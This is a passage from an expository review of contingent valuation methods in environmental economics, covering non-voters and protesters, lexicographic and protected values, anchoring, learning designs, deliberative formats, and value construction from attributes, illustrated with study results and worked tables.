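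Frey and Pirscher consider it unresolved whether including or excluding protesters distorts WTP more. Researchers who publish the average with and without protesters at least let readers see how much the result depends on that choice. In the bird survey, it would also help to separate people who objected to paying from people who could not come up with a figure, because the reasons for thinking their value is not zero differ between the two groups.

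### Offering "no answer"

A yes/no vote hides these problems because it doesn't ask for a number. Someone who thinks the polluter should pay votes no, and someone who has no idea what the good is worth may do the same. The federal panel's "no answer" option gives such people another choice, and Arrow and colleagues wanted interviewers to ask anyone who chose it why. They suggested distinguishing people who were roughly indifferent from those who needed more time or information, those who preferred another way of making the decision, and those who were bored and wanted the interview to end. This scheme is better than the bird survey's because it separates objections to the procedure from an inability to decide.

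The panel recommended a "no opinion" option for two reasons. Voters in a real referendum can stay at home, and a survey that imitates a referendum should allow for that. The panel also knew from other surveys that many people readily answer questions they do not understand, and it thought the option would reduce the pressure to do so. In ordinary national opinion polls (not CV surveys), close to a quarter of people choose "don't know" on most attitude questions if the interviewer offers it. If the interviewer doesn't, the same people pick one of the other answers.

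Carson, Hanemann and colleagues (1998), in *Referendum Design and Contingent Valuation*, tested the option with the Alaskan oil-spill questionnaire. NOAA paid for the research, and several of the team had designed the original survey. In 1993 interviewers questioned two random groups across the United States about the escort ships for oil tankers. For one group, they ended the valuation question with the words "or would you not vote". The published vote shares imply these totals:

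| | Option not offered | Option offered |
|---|---|---|
| For the programme | 158 (53%) | 167 (52%) |
| Against | 122 (41%) | 98 (30%) |
| Would not vote, or not sure | 20 (7%) | 57 (18%) |

Almost all the additional non-voters seem to have come from the opponents, and the totals show no sign of a fall in support, though there were good reasons to expect one. The option not to vote could have attracted supporters and opponents equally, as "don't know" does in opinion polls. It could have attracted indifferent people who would otherwise have split evenly. Or it could have appealed mainly to people who opposed the ships but would otherwise have voted for them because they did not like to admit their opposition to an interviewer. In each case, some votes in favour would have disappeared.

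When Carson and colleagues counted everyone who did not vote for the programme as voting against it, the lower bound on mean WTP was $52.81 without the option not to vote and $54.01 with it. The margin of error on the difference is about $11 either way, so the experiment could have missed a moderate effect. Carson and colleagues also could not reject the hypothesis that the characteristics that predicted a vote against, such as doubts about the ships, predicted non-voting in the same way.

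The result depends on how researchers count the non-voters. In the discussion paper that preceded the article, Carson, Hanemann and colleagues (1995) note that CV researchers commonly dropped people who answered "don't know". Howard Schuman, a member of the panel, later suggested counting non-voters as opponents, which the panel's report had not proposed. If researchers drop them instead, the lower bound rises to $57.27 without the option and $66.97 with it, though the difference between these two figures is not statistically significant either. Dropping non-voters is closer to a real referendum, where staying at home does not count as a vote against. The panel wanted both to imitate a referendum and to get cautious estimates, and these aims conflict here.

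The option also does little to identify protesters. People who volunteered that Exxon should pay the whole cost were significantly more likely to vote against the programme, but not significantly more likely to say they would not vote. Researchers can identify such people only by asking why they voted as they did, which the panel also recommended.

### Whether a forced vote reveals a value

Carson and colleagues conclude that people who choose not to vote would have voted against the programme if the survey had not offered that option. If so, leaving the option out loses nothing, because the votes still reflect a leaning that people already have. They suggest that the Alaskan survey worked unusually well in this respect because interviewers gave respondents a lot of information and read out reasons to vote no, so those who still voted yes were sure of their answer. They also caution that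 this is only one survey. The Exxon Valdez spill was also famous, and people who had never heard of the good might split differently when forced to choose.

The panel worried that a forced answer may have no meaning. The experiment cannot rule this out, because it compares how groups vote, and people can vote against the programme whether or not they have formed a view of its worth. Someone who is sure that the ships are worth only $20 to her will vote against them at $60, but so may someone who has no view yet and thinks it prudent to keep her money until she does. An official deciding whether to buy the ships can reasonably treat these two people alike, since neither supports the purchase. A court assessing damages cannot, because the second person's vote is not evidence of how much she lost.

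Changing a question's format can produce answers from people who would otherwise give none. In the Exxon team's companion survey on oil-spill response centres, 16 per cent of shoppers gave no number when the question was open-ended, but only 2 per cent failed to give a usable answer when it was a yes/no vote. Shoppers were randomly assigned to a format, so those who voted are unlikely to have known much more about oil spills than the others.

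Defenders of the yes/no vote rightly reply that it requires less of respondents than naming a figure. A respondent who thinks protection from oil spills is worth somewhere between $20 and $200 to her cannot name a single figure, but she can truthfully accept a cost of $10 and reject one of $1,000 based on what she already believes. If the cost is $100, however, she has no settled answer, and her vote still counts just as much in the estimate.

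## Refusal to trade off: lexicographic preferences and protected values

A respondent who would accept a cost of $10 and reject one of $1,000 accepts that money can be weighed against the good, even if she can't name an exact value. But someone who thinks no sum could make up for the loss of a species may vote against a tax to protect it, write zero or demand a million dollars, and none of these answers measures what the species is worth to her. Economists model such people as having lexicographic preferences, although textbooks have tended to dismiss this model as unrealistic.

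### A ranking with no exchange rate

A lexicographic preference is a ranking in which any amount of one good outweighs every amount of another. The name comes from dictionaries, where the first letter decides the order of two words unless both begin with the same one. Let q be the number of whales and y a person's income. She prefers the combination (q, y) to (q′, y′) if

q > q′, or q = q′ and y > y′

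A respondent with lexicographic preferences that put whales before income would choose 101 whales and an income of $1 over 100 whales and an income of $1 million. If the number of whales were the same, she would choose the higher income.

The equation for her willingness to accept (WTA) has no solution, because she considers any outcome with fewer whales worse, whatever sum she is offered. Economists often call her WTA infinite, though strictly it does not exist. The equation for her willingness to pay (WTP) has no solution either, because she would give up everything she has to save one whale and still prefer the result. But she may also state a WTP of zero, which Spash and Hanley (1994), in *Preferences, Information and Biodiversity Preservation*, explain as a protest against the idea that people can trade a species' right to exist for money. People with this preference may therefore offer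 everything, offer nothing or refuse to answer.

Hardly anyone would starve for a whale. Edwards (1986), in *Ethical Preferences and the Assessment of Existence Values*, therefore adds a minimum standard of living, M*. Below it the person puts income first, and above it she puts whales first, so

WTP = y − M* if y is above M*, and 0 otherwise

With a minimum of $30,000, the model gives these answers:

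| Income | Most she would pay to save 10 whales | Most she would pay to save 50 whales | Least she would accept to lose them |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50,000 | $20,000 | $20,000 | No sum is enough |
| $25,000 | $0 | $0 | Any sum, however small |

This modified form predicts complete scope insensitivity, since a person who will spend all her spare income to save 10 whales has nothing left to save 40 more. However, it cannot plausibly explain the survey on birds in oil ponds. The median shopper there offered $25, which would have to be all the money the household had above its minimum if the model were right. Spash and Hanley note that the minimum may depend on culture and could include a car and a television. A flexible minimum makes the model more realistic but harder to refute, because an analyst can fit almost any answer by moving the minimum.

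### Rights and donations

Stevens, Echeverria and colleagues (1991), in *Measuring the Existence Value of Wildlife*, asked people in New England about bald eagles, wild turkeys, coyotes and salmon. Hart and Latacz-Lohmann (2001), in *The Indifference Curve, Motivation, and Morality in Contingent Valuation*, report that 79 per cent agreed that all wildlife species have a right to exist regardless of any benefit or harm to people. Yet many refused to pay anything. According to Spash and Hanley, 70 per cent of respondents gave answers that fitted neither standard nor lexicographic preferences. Four fifths of the rest, or about a quarter of the whole sample, fitted the lexicographic model, and only about 6 per cent of the sample fitted standard theory.

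Hart and Latacz-Lohmann find the lexicographic explanation hard to believe. It implies that no compensation would satisfy these people if New England had 4,780 wild turkeys instead of 4,800. An absolute commitment to a species' survival is much more plausible, but a loss of 20 turkeys does not threaten the species.

Spash and Hanley surveyed 198 members of the public, interviewed in the street, and 125 students in Scotland. They described Crannoch Wood as a remnant of ancient pine forest, home to pine martens and capercaillies, that loggers would fell unless public donations to a trust saved it. Interviewers first asked each person for the largest single donation they would make. They then asked some respondents whether wild animals have a right to protection whatever it costs society, and asked others the same question about plants and trees or about ecosystems.

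Three quarters of the public sample (148 people) said yes. In theory, they should have offered everything they owned, or at least everything above their minimum. But 102 of them offered some money, with an average for the whole sample of only £8, and the other 46 offered nothing. Spash and Hanley concluded that these 46, 23 per cent of the sample, had lexicographic preferences, and treated the answers of the 102 who offered money as unreliable.

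But if belief in absolute rights had caused the refusals, people with that belief should have refused more often than everyone else. The published counts show that they did not:

| | Claimed absolute rights | Did not |
|---|---|---|
| Offered money | 102 (69%) | 31 (62%) |
| Offered nothing | 46 (31%) | 19 (38%) |

The difference could easily be due to chance. The students show a similar pattern, with 22 per cent of those who claimed absolute rights offering no money, against 26 per cent of the others. The estimate of 23 per cent is therefore probably too high. Of the 46 people, 31 explained that the law should protect biodiversity, which may only mean that they disliked leaving the job to a charity. Some of the remaining 15 may have been unable to afford a donation.

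The 102 donors may also have been more consistent than they appear. Spash and Hanley suggest that such people might vote for a law against any loss of biodiversity but, if there were no such law, would give what they could. Similarly, someone who thinks that every child has a right to schooling may give £10 to a school charity, but the £10 doesn't measure how much she values that right. If so, the donations are sincere but don't measure WTP. Frey and Pirscher's finding that most protesters on farm animal welfare had offered money suggests that such cases are common.

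### Citizens and consumers

The philosopher Mark Sagoff argued in a 1988 book that people have different roles as consumers and as citizens, and that contingent valuation surveys confuse them. As a consumer thinking of her own interests, a commuter might pay £100 a year for a faster road through an old wood. As a citizen, she might vote against the road because she thinks her county ought to protect the wood. An analyst who asks what she would pay to keep the wood, and subtracts that from the £100, treats her opinion about public policy as a personal taste. But opinions about policy need reasons, and a richer person's opinion is no better supported because she can pay more for it.

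Some economists reply that acting on principle is also a way of satisfying oneself. Hart and Latacz-Lohmann quote Robert Mitchell and Richard Carson, who wrote in 1989 that people who choose on ethical grounds gain utility from following norms they have made their own. Hart and Latacz-Lohmann point out that no evidence could refute this argument, because it defines utility as whatever people choose.

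The definition causes trouble when officials use the answers in cost-benefit analysis, which adds up gains in people's well-being. Edwards draws on the economist Amartya Sen's distinction between sympathy and commitment. A person who pays $50 to stop whaling because reports of it upset her acts from sympathy, and her payment measures how much better off she would be without whaling. If she pays because she thinks whaling is wrong, and would pay even if it made her less happy, she acts from commitment, and her payment does not measure a gain in her well-being. Spash (1998), in *Investigating Individual Motives for Environmental Action*, complains more broadly that the political emphasis on individual choice reduces people's relations with the environment to its material consequences for each of them.

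Sagoff's argument is weaker against surveys that ask for a vote. Interviewers in the Alaskan survey asked people how they would vote on a tax, which is a question for citizens, and a responsible citizen has to think about cost. His objection applies more to the next step, in which analysts convert the votes into dollars and compare the result with what consumers would gain from cheaper oil. Sagoff later accepted that CV could help a community form common values if surveys included more informed discussion.

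### Rules about actions

Psychologists have also studied these refusals. Baron and Spranca (1997), in *Protected Values*, define a protected value as one that people resist trading off against other values, especially economic ones. They propose that it expresses an absolute rule about actions rather than a preference about outcomes. A person with a lexicographic preference for forests wants as much forest as possible, so she would cut down one forest to save two, whereas a person whose rule is never to destroy a forest would refuse.

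The evidence favours the view that protected values are rules about actions. In three experiments, Ritov and Baron (1999), in *Protected values and omission bias*, found that people with protected values were more biased against harmful acts than against harmful omissions. In questions of this kind, people say how many species they would let an action wipe out to save 20 others, and the number is usually far below 19.

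Baron and Spranca found that people who resist trade-offs also tend to consider a small violation as bad as a large one, feel personally obliged to take no part in any violation, become angry at the proposal and deny that any trade-off is necessary. For example, people who want to protect forests say they should not buy shares in a company that destroys them, even if the purchase would change nothing. In *Protected Values in Malaysia, Singapore, and the United States*, Lim and Baron (1997) found the same properties in all three countries and concluded that people were not merely posturing or expressing strong feelings.

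Some answers may ignore quantity because people are applying a moral rule about actions. Hart and Latacz-Lohmann think the shoppers who read about oil ponds objected to companies killing birds through negligence, which is wrong whether 2,000 or 200,000 die. They also describe an experiment by Rebecca Boyce and colleagues with small Norfolk pine trees. Some people stated what they would pay for a tree and others what they would accept to give one up. When the experimenters said they would destroy any tree that participants sold or did not buy, both sums rose and the gap between them widened. A seller who takes money for a tree that will be destroyed is partly responsible for its death, unlike a buyer who pays to save it.

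The psychologist Philip Tetlock calls exchanging a sacred value for money a taboo trade-off. He and his colleagues define a sacred value as one that a moral community treats as infinitely important, so that even comparing it with ordinary goods is wrong. In their experiments, people who considered such exchanges reacted with moral outrage and then tried to reaffirm their own values. On this account, asking someone to price a sacred thing is offensive, and a refusal may be a response to the question itself.

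### Asking for exceptions

Baron and Leshner (2000), in *How Serious Are Expressions of Protected Values?*, tested whether such refusals survive reflection. In one experiment, 50 students considered 13 actions, such as building a dam that threatens fish with extinction, and said whether large enough benefits could ever justify each one. In 57 per cent of cases they said no. The interviewer then asked them to think of benefits that would make the action acceptable. The students found an exception to 53 per cent of their protected values but changed only 10 per cent of these answers.

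An online experiment with 63 people produced a clearer effect. Some participants had to look for exceptions for only four of the eight actions they had judged. The share of absolute refusals fell from 48 to 34 per cent for those actions and stayed about the same, at 46 and 47 per cent, for the others. Finding exceptions to one rule apparently did not lead people to question the rest.

People also relaxed their rules when the risk was small. Baron and Leshner asked 49 people whether a regulator should approve genetically engineered wheat that might, for instance, wipe out a wild plant. People who had said they would accept no harm of the kind in question still approved the wheat in 43 per cent of cases when the benefit was certain and the chance of harm was one in ten million. They approved it in about 8 per cent of cases when the chance of harm was one in ten.

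Baron and Leshner call protected values "strong opinions, weakly held", but "weakly held" seems too strong. About 70 per cent of the protected values in the online comparison survived the challenge, even though the instructions suggested that exceptions might exist, which may have encouraged people to give way. Across that experiment, participants found exceptions to 33 of the 51 protected values they were challenged on, but 20 of these exceptions involved saving more of the same thing, such as sacrificing one forest for a larger one. Only nine named a different kind of benefit. Being willing to sacrifice one forest for a larger one does not show that a person would exchange it for money, which is the trade-off a CV survey is meant to measure.

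### A settled position or a first response

If refusals express settled moral positions, people should repeat them however researchers word the question. Tanner and Medin (2004), in *Protected Values: No Omission Bias and No Framing Effects*, found that wording did not affect the choices of people with strong protected values, but robustly affected the choices of people with few of them. In a panel study, Stevens, More and Glass (1994), in *Interpretation and Temporal Stability of CV Bids for Wildlife Existence*, found that the values people place on the existence of wildlife may be fairly stable over time, but warned that analysts may often misinterpret these values. This evidence makes it unlikely that refusals are random, but it does not show that people have thought the matter through, because they can also repeat an unconsidered answer.

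Spash and Hanley's street survey suggests that many people who endorse absolute protection for nature have not thought much about what society would have to give up for it. When interviewers asked what "biodiversity" meant, the most common replies included "don't know" and "haven't a clue", and 71 per cent of respondents were totally unfamiliar with the official definition. A few minutes later, most of the same people endorsed absolute protection for animals, plants or ecosystems.

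The two readings can both be true of one person. She may have believed all her life that it is wrong to drive a species to extinction, but never have asked herself whether this forbids a one-in-a-million risk to a beetle species. On Fischhoff's view of basic values, she is applying a settled commitment to a new case. By reflecting, she learns where the rule stops, but holds it just as firmly in the cases she had in mind. This fits Baron and Leshner's results better than either reading alone, since people mostly made exceptions for tiny risks and for saving more of the same thing. When someone refuses a trade-off, an interviewer should ask what exceptions she would allow before concluding that she places infinite value on the good or is being difficult. If she still refuses, her answer is probably the best evidence of what she thinks.

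### People who named a figure and doubted it

On reflection, respondents can also doubt answers that researchers count as valid. Clark, Burgess and Harrison (2000), in *I struggled with this money business*, went back to people who had answered a CV survey on a British wetland. Government appraisers had commissioned such figures to judge a specific conservation policy, but researchers had seldom asked respondents what their figures meant. The respondents said they had struggled to give a meaningful reply, and questioned whether their WTP figures were valid.

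Interviews like these cannot show how common such doubts are. A long conversation about a figure may also create doubts that the respondent did not have when she gave it. Such doubts do not amount to a protected value, since someone who has no idea what a wetland is worth may not object to a trade-off once she understands it.

### Whether everyone has a price

Economists often reply that everyone makes these trade-offs in practice. A man who says that life is beyond price will still risk crossing a busy road to collect a cheque. The economists are right, and people make such trade-offs with nature too. People who want to protect endangered species buy goods whose production pollutes those species' habitat.

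It is less clear that such behaviour reveals what people value. A shopper who learns, after buying biscuits, where their palm oil came from may regret the purchase and keep the principle. Baron and Leshner want people to accept trade-offs, but they reject the argument from behaviour for this reason. They think public decisions should rest on the values people hold after reflection.

The argument from risk is stronger. If a person accepts a probability p of a loss L in return for a benefit B, and weighs outcomes by their probabilities, then

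p × L < B, so L < B ÷ p

Someone who accepts a one-in-ten-million risk of an extinction for a benefit worth $1 must place a finite value on the loss, of less than $10 million. Treating so small a risk as zero fails as a general policy, because a government that takes the same risk ten million times should expect about one extinction. This argument is strong against lexicographic preferences about outcomes but much weaker against rules about actions, because every driver accepts a small risk of killing a pedestrian, yet very few would run one over for money.

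Another version of the reply is that no government can spend everything on protecting forests, so it has to choose. This is true, and people with protected values can often make such choices. Baron and Leshner asked people to imagine being president and having to cut one of two programmes they wanted to protect. In 66 per cent of cases, respondents saw nothing immoral in cutting either one. But choosing between programmes does not require a price. A legislature can rank them, or protect some forests by law and spend the remaining money elsewhere. An economist can calculate the price that its choice implies, but this does not show that voters had that price in mind.

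Refusals still create a problem for cost-benefit analysis. Its usual standard, the Kaldor–Hicks test, approves a project if the winners could compensate the losers and still be better off. If even one loser would accept no amount of compensation, the project fails, however much everyone else gains. Hanley, Spash and Walker (1995), in *Problems in valuing the benefits of biodiversity protection*, conclude that the test is incompatible with lexicographic preferences, and that the more people hold such preferences, the less cost-benefit analysis can justify a decision.

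Most surveys avoid this problem by asking for WTP, which cannot exceed what a person has. Knetsch (1994), in *Environmental Valuation*, objects that losses should be measured by WTA, as the Alaskan team accepted in principle. In one survey he cites, duck hunters would pay an average of $247 to save a marsh but would demand $1,044 to give it up. This gap does not prove a moral objection, since people also demand more for a coffee mug they own than they would pay for it. But the choice of measure matters far more for someone who would refuse any compensation. If analysts take her WTA answer literally, she can block the project alone, but if they ask for her WTP and she offers £12, she counts for less than a richer neighbour who would pay £50 to keep the view.

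## Practice, discussion and guided construction as remedies

Many respondents are willing to weigh an unfamiliar good against money but have no idea how. They hear about the good, get one question and have a few minutes to answer. Researchers have tried to help by giving them practice questions, by giving them time to think and discuss, and by taking them through the valuation in small steps. This help might make answers steadier from one week to the next, or more sensitive to the amount of the good. But it might only make a person's later answers agree with her first, which looks like an improvement but isn't one if the first answer was arbitrary.

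### Practice

When a survey follows one yes/no question with another at a different cost, the two votes imply values that are highly correlated but "definitely not identical", according to *Estimation using contingent valuation data from a 'dichotomous choice with follow-up' questionnaire*. If respondents had settled values, the two would be identical. Someone with a settled value of $40, for example, would accept a cost of $30 and reject one of $60, whichever she heard first.

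In *Learning design contingent valuation (LDCV)*, Bateman, Burgess and colleagues (2008) investigated whether such anomalies fade with practice. Each respondent answered a yes/no question and a follow-up about one good, then did the same for other goods. According to the OECD, the goods were mutually exclusive. A respondent who had accepted one therefore did not have to imagine already owning it when she valued the next.

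Bateman and colleagues compared three accounts of how people value a good. If people arrive with well-formed values, their first vote should be sound. If they discover their values through practice, early votes should show anomalies that fade. If an arbitrary starting figure determines all later votes, its influence should last. The study found that preferences converged on what standard theory expects as people repeated the task. The researchers therefore rejected both ready-made values and a lasting arbitrary anchor, and concluded that people learn their preferences.

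The OECD therefore advises survey designers to include follow-up or practice questions, and analysts to focus on the last answer in a series rather than the first. This conflicts with the usual preference for a single vote.

Respondents were probably learning, in part, how the survey worked. Bateman and colleagues also found that people had to know the rules of the hypothetical market before they gave reliable answers. The first time a respondent is asked about a second cost, she may think the interviewer is haggling, but by the fourth good she knows a second cost always follows. Her answers then improve, even if she has learned nothing about what the goods are worth to her.

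### Coherent arbitrariness

The idea of a lasting anchor comes from Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec, in *Coherent Arbitrariness* (2003). They showed 55 business students six products and asked whether they would buy each one at a price equal to the last two digits of their social security number. The students then stated the most they would pay. They knew that either answer might lead to a real purchase. Here are the averages for four of the products:

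| Product | Lowest fifth of numbers | Highest fifth of numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Cordless trackball | $8.64 | $26.18 |
| Cordless keyboard | $16.09 | $55.64 |
| Average wine | $8.64 | $27.91 |
| Rare wine | $11.73 | $37.55 |

A meaningless number roughly tripled what students would pay, yet more than 95 per cent of them valued the keyboard above the trackball and the rare wine above the average one. Ariely and colleagues suggest that people start with a range of acceptable prices. A student who might pay anything from $5 to $30 for the average wine has to decide whether to accept $25. If she says yes, she must value the rare wine at more than $25 to be consistent, so her later prices are orderly even though they depend on an arbitrary first decision.

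Wine is familiar to most people, but its quality is hard to judge from a description, so Ariely and colleagues also tested something people could experience in full before pricing it. They had 132 people listen to an unpleasant noise for 30 seconds, then asked one group whether they would listen again for 10 cents and another group whether they would for 50 cents. Participants then stated the least they would accept to hear each of nine further noises. The 10-cent group wanted an average of 40 cents, and the 50-cent group wanted 60. The gap did not shrink over the nine rounds, although people heard the noise again whenever they won the right to be paid for it.

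In both groups, the price rose with the length of the noise. It averaged 28 cents for 10 seconds and 66 cents for 60 seconds, a scope elasticity of 0.47. The Lofoten oil-spill survey had a much lower elasticity of 0.12, but each listener priced every length of noise and could compare them.

A further experiment shows how such comparisons can produce sensitivity to scope. Ninety students priced noises of 100, 300 and 600 seconds, half of them starting with the shortest and half with the longest. The opening prices hardly reflected the length, at $3.78 for 100 seconds and $5.16 for 600. By the last question, the students who had started with the shortest noise wanted $7.15 for 600 seconds, and those who had started with the longest wanted only $2.01 for 100. The elasticity between groups rose from 0.17 to 0.71. This happened because both groups had picked a similar figure at the start and then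 moved away from it in opposite directions, but a researcher who kept only the final answers would conclude that practice had taught people to take quantity into account.

Other economists have since repeated experiments of this kind and found much weaker anchoring, so nobody should expect an irrelevant number to triple prices as a rule. The logical point does not depend on the size of the effect. Let v(n, s) be the average value that a group states at its nth question after starting from price s. If people are discovering a value, then

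v(n, high s) − v(n, low s) → 0 as n grows

Consistency only concerns how one group's answers fit together, so each group can be consistent even if the gap between groups doesn't narrow. To test whether people discover their values through repetition, researchers have to start random groups at different prices and see whether their values converge. *Testing preference formation in learning design contingent valuation (LDCV)*, a study of premiums for renewable energy in Chile, therefore separates consistent values that people discover through repetition from consistent values shaped by the preceding price.

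Even if the gap closes, both groups may have converged on something else they shared, such as the middle of the survey's price list. McNair, Bennett and Hensher (2010), in *A comparison of responses to single and repeated discrete choice questions*, found that the costs in earlier questions influenced people's later choices. They asked homeowners in the Australian Capital Territory about replacing overhead wires with underground ones. Some homeowners got one yes/no question and others got four, which offered similar improvements at quite different costs. Answers to the first of the four did not differ significantly from answers to the single question, but average WTP appeared to fall after that.

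McNair and colleagues offer three explanations. Homeowners may have rejected an expensive offer in the hope of getting a cheaper one they had seen earlier. They may have felt that, having accepted a cheap offer, they already had the improvement and would lose money by paying more. Or they may have used the costs as a clue to what underground wires were worth. Under all three explanations, the last answer in a series is the most open to influence from the researcher's choice of prices, so there is good reason to be wary of the OECD's advice to rely on it. The OECD also suggests practising on unrelated goods and then voting once on the good that matters, which avoids much of this problem.

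Outside surveys, people can practise with the good itself. *A Theory of Preference Discovery* (Delaney, Jacobson and Moenig, 2025) shows that even then they may never learn what they want, because trying one thing means going without another. In the paper's model, choices eventually settle, but not necessarily on what the person would truly prefer. Learning is less likely when a good is rare, expensive or available only in large quantities. The survival of a remote species is an extreme case, because a respondent can practise answering questions about it but can't try out a world without the species and then change her mind.

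### A week to think

Time and discussion may help where practice cannot. *Valuing the non-market benefits of wild goose conservation* (MacMillan, Philip and colleagues, 2002) tested the "market stall", a format in which small groups meet for an hour and again a week later. The topic was wild geese in Scotland, where the government compensates farmers for the crops the geese damage. The 52 participants, in eight groups, read about the geese, questioned a moderator and talked among themselves. At the end of the first meeting, they privately marked on a payment card how much extra tax their household would pay each year. They kept a diary during the week and then answered again. For comparison, 51 people answered the same payment card in ordinary interviews at home.

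| Average WTP per household | Interview | After first meeting | After second meeting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would definitely pay | £15.29 | £3.67 | £4.49 |
| Would probably pay | £23.02 | £12.83 | £8.79 |

MacMillan and colleagues think the lower figures may be closer to the truth, because people usually say they would pay more than they do. But this argument would support any format that lowers the answers, for whatever reason. The table also shows that the week of reflection cannot explain most of the difference, because the amount people would definitely pay was already far below the interview figure at the end of the first meeting and did not change significantly afterwards. Unless the gap is partly due to chance in such small samples, something in that first hour must have mattered more. It could have been the discussion, the fuller information or the privacy of the sealed envelope, since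 people in the interviews had to state their answers aloud. MacMillan and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test these separately.

Some participants clearly reconsidered. One lowered his figure after a television programme about tigers in India persuaded him that he and his family cared more about tigers than about geese. In an ordinary survey he would have had no such reminder, which is how embedding arises. The most that participants would definitely pay changed for 37 per cent of them, about as many upwards as downwards. The correlation between participants' two answers was 0.59, but the OECD cites a review that found correlations between 0.5 and 0.9 when people simply took a survey twice. The market stall therefore did not make answers noticeably steadier, and many of the changes may be the ordinary variation of a repeated survey.

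The meetings made participants less certain. In the interviews, 75 per cent of responses to the sums on the card were "definitely would pay" or "definitely would not", compared with 55 per cent after the first meeting and 64 per cent after the second. The certainty in the interviews was partly feigned. One person admitted to avoiding the "not sure" boxes for fear of prolonging the interview, and another had friends waiting for her. Certainty partly recovered over the week, which fits the finding in *Ambivalent statements in contingent valuation studies* (Svedsater, 2007) that people given considerable time to think become less ambivalent and lower the sums they had been least sure of paying.

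There is better evidence that the participants' answers were meaningful. Personal characteristics and attitudes, such as household size and the priority people gave to geese, explained about 37 per cent of the variation in WTP after the second meeting, against 17 per cent in the interviews. Brouwer, Powe and colleagues found that participants supported both individual payment questions and public discussion, and suggest combining the two.

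The goose study offers little evidence on scope, however. Half the participants valued a project for endangered geese only and half valued one for all the species, but 26 people per project are far too few for a serious external scope test. Small samples are the format's main weakness because meetings are expensive, but video could help. Sandorf, Aanesen and Navrud (2016), in *Valuing unfamiliar and complex environmental goods*, showed an internet panel the same visual presentation of cold-water coral that people had seen in Norwegian workshops, and found that the two methods did equally well at sampling. However, people watching a video cannot question the presenter or hear other participants' concerns.

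### Pictures of quantity

Better presentation has a stronger record than discussion of making WTP sensitive to scope. The OECD describes a study by Corso and colleagues (2000) in which people's WTP reflected the size of a risk reduction when they saw it in a picture as well as hearing about it, but not when they only heard about it. Alberini and colleagues (2004) then used a grid of 1,000 squares, with red squares for deaths, to ask Canadians and Americans about cutting their risk of dying over ten years by 1 or 5 in 1,000. This is a demanding test because WTP for the larger reduction should be about five times as high.

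| | Median WTP, 1 in 1,000 | Median WTP, 5 in 1,000 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada, more confident | $126 | $414 | 3.3 |
| Canada, less confident | $136 | $268 | 2.0 |
| United States, more confident | $23 | $205 | 8.9 |
| United States, less confident | $236 | $445 | 1.9 |

The ratios for people who felt more confident in their answers, 3.3 and 8.9, did not differ significantly from 5, but neither is close to it. The ratios for the other respondents were well below 5. Confident people may also have been better with numbers before they saw any grid. Selecting them after the survey identifies some good answers but does not improve the rest.

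The OECD also suggests the procedure from the Vancouver survey, in which people value a large good first and then allocate part of that sum to a smaller good inside it. This removes the inconsistency of valuing the part above the whole only by preventing people from expressing it.

### Building a value from its parts

In 1993, the decision researchers Robin Gregory, Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic proposed that analysts should stop asking people to price a complex good in one step and instead openly help them construct a value. They compared the analyst's role to that of an architect rather than an archaeologist. In their method, the analyst breaks the good into attributes, the respondent judges how much each one matters, and the analyst adds up the results.

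Suppose a coastal town is considering a reserve that would protect a reef but eliminate 40 fishing jobs. The analyst lists three attributes and describes the worst and best level of each. The respondent imagines all three at their worst and chooses which improvement she would make first. She chooses to save the fish nursery. That improvement gets 100 points, and she rates the other two relative to it.

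| Attribute, worst to best | Full change | No reserve | 500 km² reserve | 1,000 km² reserve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reef protected, 0 to 1,000 km² | 60 | 0 | 30 | 60 |
| Fish nursery, lost to saved | 100 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Fishing jobs, 40 lost to none lost | 40 | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | | 40 | 130 | 160 |

The smaller reserve is 90 points better than no reserve, and the larger one is 120 points better. To turn points into money, the analyst needs one price. If the respondent would pay $20 a year to save the 40 jobs, then 40 points are worth $20 and each point is worth 50 cents, so

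WTP = (points with the reserve − points without it) × $0.50

which comes to $45 for the smaller reserve and $60 for the larger.

This helps because the respondent never has to price a reef, and she has to consider the jobs, which she might otherwise have forgotten. Anyone who disagrees with the result can see which judgment produced it and how changing that judgment would affect it. The answers are also sensitive to scope, but only because the analyst assumed that 500 km² earns half the points of 1,000 km², so a scope test would mostly check the analyst's arithmetic.

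The choice of attributes is harder to defend. If another analyst adds a line for rare sponges that live on the reef, and the respondent gives their survival 50 points, the value of the smaller reserve rises from $45 to $70. Either she was already thinking of the sponges when she rated the reef, in which case the method counts them twice, or the original list left out something she cares about. With an unfamiliar good she may not know which is true, and she will probably accept whatever list a well-prepared analyst shows her. The list can then determine what comes to mind, as the other goods did in the embedding experiments. Having residents, fishing crews and biologists draw up the list together would reduce any one analyst's influence, but somebody would still have to decide whom to invite.

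The single price is another weak point. If an irrelevant number led the respondent to offer $40 for the jobs instead of $20, the two reserves would be worth $90 and $120. Their ratio would be the same, and the table would not reveal the problem. The points may be more reliable than the price, since Ariely and colleagues found that their anchors did not change how people ranked the noise against other nuisances by annoyance. But in another of their experiments, people chose between an unpleasant drink and an unpleasant noise, with no money involved. Those who had first considered one minute of noise would bear up to 82 seconds of it to avoid the drink, while those who had first considered three minutes would bear up to 162 seconds. Trade-offs between attributes can therefore be arbitrary too, even if rankings are stable.

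*Contingent valuation design and data treatment* (2008) makes a broader objection to such remedies. It argues that researchers design surveys so that respondents have to behave like an idealised rational agent, and then exclude those who do not for having the "wrong motives". Guided construction is open to this complaint because someone with a protected value cannot enter "never" in a column of points. If the analyst records 100 for her, the calculation treats her refusal as a strong preference that enough jobs could outweigh.

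### Prices agreed by a group

Deliberative monetary valuation goes further than the market stall by making group discussion part of how people form their values, and it sometimes asks the group for a joint figure. One of its models is the citizens' jury, in which about 12 people hear witnesses for two or three days and agree on a course of action. Juries are not naturally suited to pricing. Spash recalls a European project that was meant to test how a jury's deliberation would affect individual WTP. The researchers ended up treating the jury and the CV survey separately, because they felt that the jury's open conclusions were too different from the survey's closed question.

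The meaning of a group's figure depends on the question asked. Suppose five people discuss a goose reserve and then privately write down what it is worth to their own households: £0, £5, £10, £20 and £100. The average is £27, and if the five are typical, an analyst can multiply it by the number of households to estimate the total benefit. If the moderator instead asks what every household should fairly pay, the same five might agree on £12. The person who would pay £100 may accept that poorer neighbours cannot afford that much, and the person who would pay nothing may think a small tax reasonable because others love geese. Multiplying £12 by the number of households gives the revenue from a tax the group considers fair, not the benefit of the reserve, so a cost-benefit analysis should not combine it with ordinary WTP.

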